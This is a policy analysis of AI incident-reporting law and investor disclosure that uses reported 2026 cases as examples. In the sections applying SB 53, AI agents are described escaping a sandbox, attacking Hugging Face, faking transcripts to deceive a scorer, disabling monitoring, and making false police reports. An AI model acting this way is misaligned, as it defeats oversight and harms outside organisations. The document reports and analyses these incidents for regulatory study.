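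SB 53 gives employees some protection if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a journalist. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The main weakness is that the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that this excludes thousands of junior staff, along with freelancers and outside partners. A researcher at OpenAI who came across the agents' message board while working on something else would probably have had to rely on California's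 general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

SB 53 is narrower than earlier versions. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry then weakened SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that limited some kinds of incident to events that cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. Lawmakers made one provision stricter by lowering the death toll that defines a catastrophe, which an earlier version had set at more than 100.

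### Applying the definitions to the breaches

Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face attack, so it isn't either of the two kinds of incident that require a death or injury. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct in the definition of a catastrophic risk, but no published account puts the damage near the $1 billion threshold.

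The remaining kind of incident is deception of the developer, the only kind that doesn't require a victim. The agents faked parts of their transcripts to deceive an automatic scorer that OpenAI had built, but a lawyer could argue that a program that marks a test is not part of a company's "controls or monitoring". The sandbox was clearly a control, but the agents got out of it by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously a deceptive technique.

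The attack would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which would have made the increased risk awkward for the company to deny.

The California law's exception for evaluations is narrower than press reports have suggested. It applies only to the clause on deception, and covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception probably would not have applied. If the agents had caused a death during the test, OpenAI would have had to report it. The federal AI Kill Switch Act has a much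 broader exclusion for tests.

Snow's answer was defensible when he gave it, 16 days before METR published its evidence of faked transcripts. That evidence strengthens the case for a report, but the case is still not strong. The agency does not seem to have changed its position, since a spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If the attack had qualified on July 20, when OpenAI connected it to its own models, the report would have been due on August 4.

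The law applies less clearly to Anthropic's four break-ins. They caused no injury and no damage on the required scale. The clause on deception covers only deception "against the frontier developer", so a model's lies to anyone else don't have to be reported unless someone is hurt. Anthropic's accounts of the break-ins describe Claude attacking outside companies rather than deceiving Anthropic. Mythos 5 invented people during AISI's test, but it used them against the maintainer of a public software project. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police falls outside the law for the same reason, and on the published facts, so does OpenAI's access to Australian government websites.

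A less publicised finding may come closest to meeting the definition. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The clause on deception describes disabling monitoring, and the exception for evaluations would not apply if this happened in ordinary internal work. Whether OpenAI had to report it depends on how the agents did it and how dangerous that was, neither of which is clear from the published account.

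OpenAI's public statements about the Hugging Face attack do not show whether it filed a report. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, a spokesperson lists stronger safeguards, notices to affected organisations and published findings. Neither statement mentions SB 53. The company could have filed a confidential report without announcing it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that oversees the law, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

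### What the state learned by asking

California appears to have learned more through its attorney general, Rob Bonta, than through the reporting duty. Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company.

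California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those cases met the threshold for reporting, the state's first annual summary could truthfully record no incidents at OpenAI in 2026, and a legislator who read only that summary would not learn about them.

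Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, so the total could be much higher. More importantly, Bonta is also asking the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

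Before SB 53 took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce it. The investigation fits this criticism because it resulted from a public announcement by Hugging Face and posts by OpenAI, all published voluntarily.

### New York and the European Union

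Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to the summer's breaches. It probably would not have covered most of them anyway, because amendments in early 2026 brought its definitions close to California's. The main difference is that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee AI developers.

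Other states are following California. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, notes that the law has inspired a similar framework in Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If these states adopt California's definition of an incident, their laws will have the same gaps.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The threshold for property damage is far lower than California's $1 billion, and Hugging Face could have argued that losing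 control of whole clusters of servers met it.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds reporting deadlines. Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Under the five-day rule, an initial report on the Hugging Face incident would have been due around July 25.

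The AI Act does not cover models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never sold the prototype behind most of the attack. It released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, two days before the agents reached Hugging Face, so a duty to report would have depended on Sol's small share of the attack. The European Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2, 2026, after the attack had ended. Reports to the Commission's AI Office are also confidential.

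| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| **What counts** | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Close to California's definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights laws |
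| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Telling victims, the public or only the state

A company can describe an unfixed weakness in a confidential report without revealing it to attackers. The legislature gave a similar reason for exempting SB 53 reports from public records law. Confidentiality also prevents people outside government from using the information to protect themselves.

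California passed the first data-breach notification law in 2002, and every American state now requires companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared states before and after they adopted such laws and found that identity theft caused by data breaches fell by 6.1 per cent on average. The effect is modest, and the data came from consumer complaints, which miss many cases, but it is evidence that notifying people can prevent some harm even after their data has been stolen.

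SB 53 does not require labs to tell victims about an incident. This is arguably a worse flaw than the high threshold, because the organisations Claude broke into had not noticed, and the Australian authorities waited weeks to hear from OpenAI. Data-breach laws do not require labs to tell victims either, because they apply to the company that held the data, which in July was Hugging Face, and not to the company whose agents took it.

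The best evidence that publicising safety records improves safety comes from American mines. After 2010, federal law required mining companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up those records on a government website, so the law changed only where they appeared. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners the law did not cover. Relative to the other mines, injuries fell by 13 per cent and citations for safety violations by 11 per cent. Productivity also fell slightly, suggesting that the companies gave up some of it to improve safety.

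Mine owners might have lowered the injury figures by reporting fewer injuries. But citations fell by nearly as much, and they are harder to manipulate because government inspectors issue them. AI labs have no equivalent inspectors, so if labs reported fewer incidents under a similar rule, readers would struggle to tell whether the labs had become safer or were just leaving incidents out.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic recommended in an October 15 letter to Newsom that developers' safety claims be independently assessed, with the assessments paid for from a common state-controlled fund instead of by the company under review (*Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a Russian report, 2026). In its own letter five days later, OpenAI also backed independent technical assessment, plus an annual audit of whether companies follow their own rules.

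### Near misses, penalties and immunity

SB 1047 would have covered some near misses. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously, and not at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have argued that the attack only revealed the risk of critical harm and did not increase it.

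Aviation shows why reports of near misses are worth collecting. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline. Labs that buy tests from the same contractor, as Anthropic and Meta did from Irregular, could similarly share a hazard without hearing each other's warnings.

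The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to the crash by starting a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. It removes names before sharing reports, and a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Airlines must report accidents separately, and the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings.

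The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will describe their mistakes if they trust whoever receives the reports. Its effect on safety is much harder to measure because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

Copying the aviation reporting system for AI would require care in deciding who gets immunity. The aviation system mostly protects individual pilots and controllers, not companies that neglect maintenance. The closest AI equivalent would protect an engineer who reports that agents have found a way onto the internet, but leave the lab liable if it ignores the report.

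California gives labs no immunity for reporting incidents. Bonta's office also gave other companies a reason to be careful when it used the figure of 80, from OpenAI's own answers, in the press release announcing the lawsuit. A lab that counts its failures thoroughly has a larger number to hand over. But if reporting protected a company from every lawsuit, the worst offenders would benefit most. One compromise would be to reduce the penalty for labs that report promptly and keep the full penalty for labs that conceal incidents.

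SB 53's timing rule also gives labs a reason not to search their test records, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident. An amendment that OpenAI requested in August would help. It would require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047. The amendment would not cover incidents like Claude's false police tip, which bypassed nobody's security.

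### The risk of too many reports

A broad duty to report could give regulators more reports than they can read. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most were not known to have caused tangible harm. If a state received 30,000 such reports a year, spending 15 minutes on each would take about four full-time staff, and spending a day on each would take more than 130.

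Penalties for missed reports can worsen over-reporting. American banks must report suspicious transactions and face large fines if they miss one, so they report when in doubt, and the government receives more than four million reports a year. Takáts (2011) calls this "crying wolf" and shows that higher fines can leave investigators with less useful information, because the important reports get lost among those filed only to avoid fines.

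These numbers are an argument against requiring labs to report every odd thing a model does, but a much weaker one against requiring them to report when a model enters, alters or deceives an outside organisation without permission. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control is fewer than two a week over a year, and not all of those reached outside systems. A state office could read that many reports closely. Labs could report other odd behaviour as quarterly totals by type, with the number of runs searched, and the office could ask for details where a total looked strange.

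Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's break-ins, the Australian websites and the German website that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's agents hijacked in May. It would need an exception for harmless contact, because web-browsing agents routinely do trivial things without permission.

On September 16, OpenAI voluntarily published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour, in which it promised to favour openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI can withdraw that promise at any time, and its competitors have not made the same promise.

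California may soon turn some of this into law. On September 18, Newsom signed an order giving state agencies until November 16 to recommend further safeguards. In their October letters, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported wider incident reporting, including cases where a model gets around its restrictions or exceeds its authority. At a hearing on October 27, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once the legislature returns (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

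## What companies tell investors about AI failures

Reports under SB 53 go to a state office and stay confidential. But a company that sells shares to the American public must describe its main risks in public documents, and investors can sue if those documents mislead them. Anthropic filed such a document in October 2026, three months after announcing its break-ins, so readers can compare what it told investors with what it told everyone else.

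### Why a filing differs from a blog post

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires companies to disclose *material* risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a share. To decide whether a possible future event is material, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

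A company can be liable for a false statement about a material fact, or for a *half-truth*, which is accurate but misleads because of what it omits. A typical half-truth warns that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Altaba, the company formerly called Yahoo, agreed to pay $35 million over a large data breach it had not disclosed. The next year Facebook paid $100 million for telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew someone already had.

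Companies are harder to punish for saying nothing at all. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under one of the main anti-fraud provisions. The law is stricter for a *prospectus*, the document that offers new shares. Buyers can sue if the company left out a material fact it had to include, and they do not have to prove that it meant to deceive them.

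Anti-fraud law can apply to any public statement that investors rely on, including blog posts. But a lab chooses whether to write a post and what to cover, and readers who own no shares generally cannot sue under these laws. OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face described the escape but did not mention that on July 5 staff had found agents in control of the same program. If OpenAI had been a listed company, a shareholder's lawyer would have examined that post for half-truths.

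### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI later causes. They took incidents from three public databases. Editors choose the entries for two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, while the OECD's monitor groups news reports. After merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, about two-thirds from the OECD.

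All three databases depend on press coverage. They miss incidents that no journalist reported, and they contain too many cases involving large companies in English-speaking countries. Claude's break-ins could not have appeared in them before Anthropic published its account.

The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to assign each incident one of 24 risk types and to identify the companies that supplied or used the AI system. They used the same model to find AI risks in 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A human coder checked samples of both and agreed closely with the model (Cohen's kappa of 0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

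Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company that files with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings both before and after. For each of the 1,901, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk when the incident began and whether it did so in its next filing. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, and Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or afterwards.

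Companies disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 44.8 per cent of cases, only afterwards in 5.2 per cent, and never in the remaining half.

| Kind of harm | Matched incidents | Risk type never disclosed | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures (errors, unreliability, security flaws) | 796 | 33% | 61% in 2016–19, 19% in 2024–26 |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society | 203 | 60% | 85% before 2024, 3% since |
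| Harms to society (disinformation, surveillance, damage to the supply of news, concentration of power) | 169 | 98% | 99% before 2024, 96% since |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% | 68% in 2022, 26% in early 2026 |

The difference in disclosure rates between system failures and harms to society is too large to be due to chance. Companies had disclosed 1 per cent of the harms to society beforehand, compared with 29 per cent when the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents.

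An incident seldom changed what a company wrote about the risk. In 88 per cent of the 845 cases where the company disclosed the risk both before and after the incident, the warning stayed the same or changed without adding anything about that risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mainly disclose harms in these filings when the harms cost them money. People who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy can complain or sue, but no particular person can claim compensation when the public becomes less informed. Even when companies warn about unsafe AI, they often name only themselves as the party that might suffer, as they did for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in that category.

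### What the matching can miss

The 50 per cent disclosure rate probably overstates how much companies disclosed. A match means that a filing mentioned the right type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Broader categories reduce the share of cases in which companies never disclosed the risk, but it was still 42 per cent with seven risk types instead of 24, and 26 per cent when any mention of AI harm counted.

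Some of the improvement since 2022 may be boilerplate. The share of large American listed companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. Cybersecurity warnings spread in a similar way after the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Companies began to warn of attacks whether or not they were especially exposed, and their warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

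The study could not cover OpenAI or Anthropic because neither filed reports as a listed company. Yet OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A missing disclosure does not prove that a company broke the law. An incident that injures a worker, for example, may be too small to matter to Amazon's investors, and the researchers had no data on what each incident cost.

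### What the largest companies acknowledge

Companies also describe risks in sustainability reports and on their websites. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers these sources as well as annual reports for 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample is the top 100 by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. A language model coded 539 documents against the same 24 risk types, and people checked every result.

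Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate that 62 per cent acknowledged none, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 70. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

Five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities or the pressure to release AI before it is safe, although a panel of 272 experts had rated both among the most severe risks. Among companies that build general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Few listed companies build such models, so these percentages probably rest on a small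 number of firms. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the test breaches.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that companies do not yet disclose AI risk well enough to build trust among the public or regulators. They did not test how anyone reacts to the disclosures, but a reader would struggle to tell a company that manages a risk well from one that has copied a warning, so a frank company has little chance of earning credit for its frankness. The researchers want a standard list of risks, with companies stating what they do about each one. They cite Britain's carbon reporting rules as a precedent, because listed companies there cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the rules took effect. Evidence from American mines also suggests that companies behave better when they have to report.

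### Anthropic's prospectus beside its posts

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the SEC on June 1, 2026, and made the filing public on October 26. An S-1 contains the prospectus for a company's first sale of shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, used 38 pages to list its risks.

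The length is weak evidence of candour. Companies going public usually list every risk they can think of, because a specific warning helps defend them if the risk comes true. Unlike most of the press, the blogger thezvi thought the document played down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentions the risk to human existence only briefly and in the passive voice.

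Anthropic is in one respect more critical of Claude in its IPO filing than it was in its first public account of the breaches. In July, the company mostly blamed the test set-up. It also wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a critic's list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the prospectus warns that models may get into third-party systems against a user's intentions, and that such "misaligned behavior" could have worse consequences as models gain autonomy.

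Anthropic had better evidence by October than in July, and it had already largely withdrawn its July explanation in an ordinary public post in September. Securities law may also have encouraged the change in its explanation, since a company that blamed only a faulty connection would look bad if a model later attacked someone when no connection was faulty.

Anthropic's prospectus cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of Claude entering other organisations' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Warning only that Claude *might* do this would have repeated Facebook's mistake. The prospectus also describes a past case of misuse, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets and got into a few of them (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts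 Doomsday*).

Anthropic's public posts are sometimes more informative than what it tells investors. In September it announced that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week had gone to safety. Wang and Soni (2026) read a draft of the prospectus that month for *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* and found no figure for safety spending, only a warning that the returns on it were unclear. But Anthropic did tell investors in the draft that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

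### The threshold for AI-driven research

Anthropic has set an internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", meaning AI that greatly speeds up the development of new models. In an amended filing, Anthropic told investors that it may soon reach this threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The warning concerned future models, and the company had not identified any existing model as past the threshold.

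Anthropic also admitted to investors that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration promptly and might miss one again. This fits the finding by METR, an outside reviewer, that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. After that finding, a prospectus that described slow detection only as a future risk would be easy to challenge in a lawsuit.

Investors may welcome faster AI research even though it worries safety researchers. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus makes AI that improves AI the core of the business plan and warns that rivals will win if the company fails to achieve it. A lab therefore has a reason to emphasise how fast its research is accelerating when it sells shares, and to understate it when it defends its safety record. Liability for misstatements is only a rough check on both, because even METR could not measure the speed-up precisely.

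### What a share sale adds to the incentives

Anthropic hoped to sell about $100 billion of shares, and people familiar with the matter expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. At $1.5 trillion, the average losses in the earlier study of cyber-attacks would be about $11 billion (0.72 per cent) for a company that disclosed an attack promptly and $53 billion (3.56 per cent) for a company whose attack was exposed by outsiders. These figures only indicate the scale, since the companies in that study were not AI labs.

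Hiding a breach also creates a legal risk. If a company sold $100 billion of shares and they fell by 3.56 per cent when a hidden breach came out, the buyers would have lost about $3.6 billion and could try to recover it from the company. So a lab that finds a serious breach shortly before a share sale has a strong reason to disclose it in the prospectus, even if the victims don't know about it.

Warning investors in advance may also reduce the effect of an AI incident on a company's share price. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, who found that prices react less when the company had already disclosed that type of risk. But a vague warning might be enough to have this effect, so the finding gives companies little reason to describe particular failures in detail.

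Companies preparing to sell shares also have reasons to say little. Bad news just before the sale can lower the price, and the law restricts publicity while an offering is pending. Anthropic's June notice said little more than that it had submitted a draft, and cited the SEC rule that permits such notices (Anthropic, 2026). Staff who speak freely also become a problem. When Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of extinction in September, a commentary in The State of AI argued that no bank selling the shares would want such a headline in the weeks before the company met investors. This is evidence against the theory that labs stage alarming news as marketing, at least for warnings of that kind.

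Anthropic announced four break-ins and the false tip to the Philadelphia police while its share sale was pending, between the confidential draft in June and the public filing in October. Lawyers may have favoured publication, since the company would have had to consider whether the prospectus should mention the break-ins anyway. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, which gives its directors some legal room to publish incidents even at a financial cost to shareholders.

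A rival's failure to disclose problems with its AI can also hurt Anthropic's shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models weren't involved. That gives the company a financial reason, apart from its views on safety, to want rules that make every lab disclose such problems.

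A listed company must report a material cyber-attack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. The rule covers intrusions that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it applies more naturally to a victim like Hugging Face than to the lab whose agents broke in. Some researchers have proposed that companies report AI incidents on the same form. Even under that proposal, Claude's false tip about a murder would probably not qualify, because it cost Anthropic's investors almost nothing.
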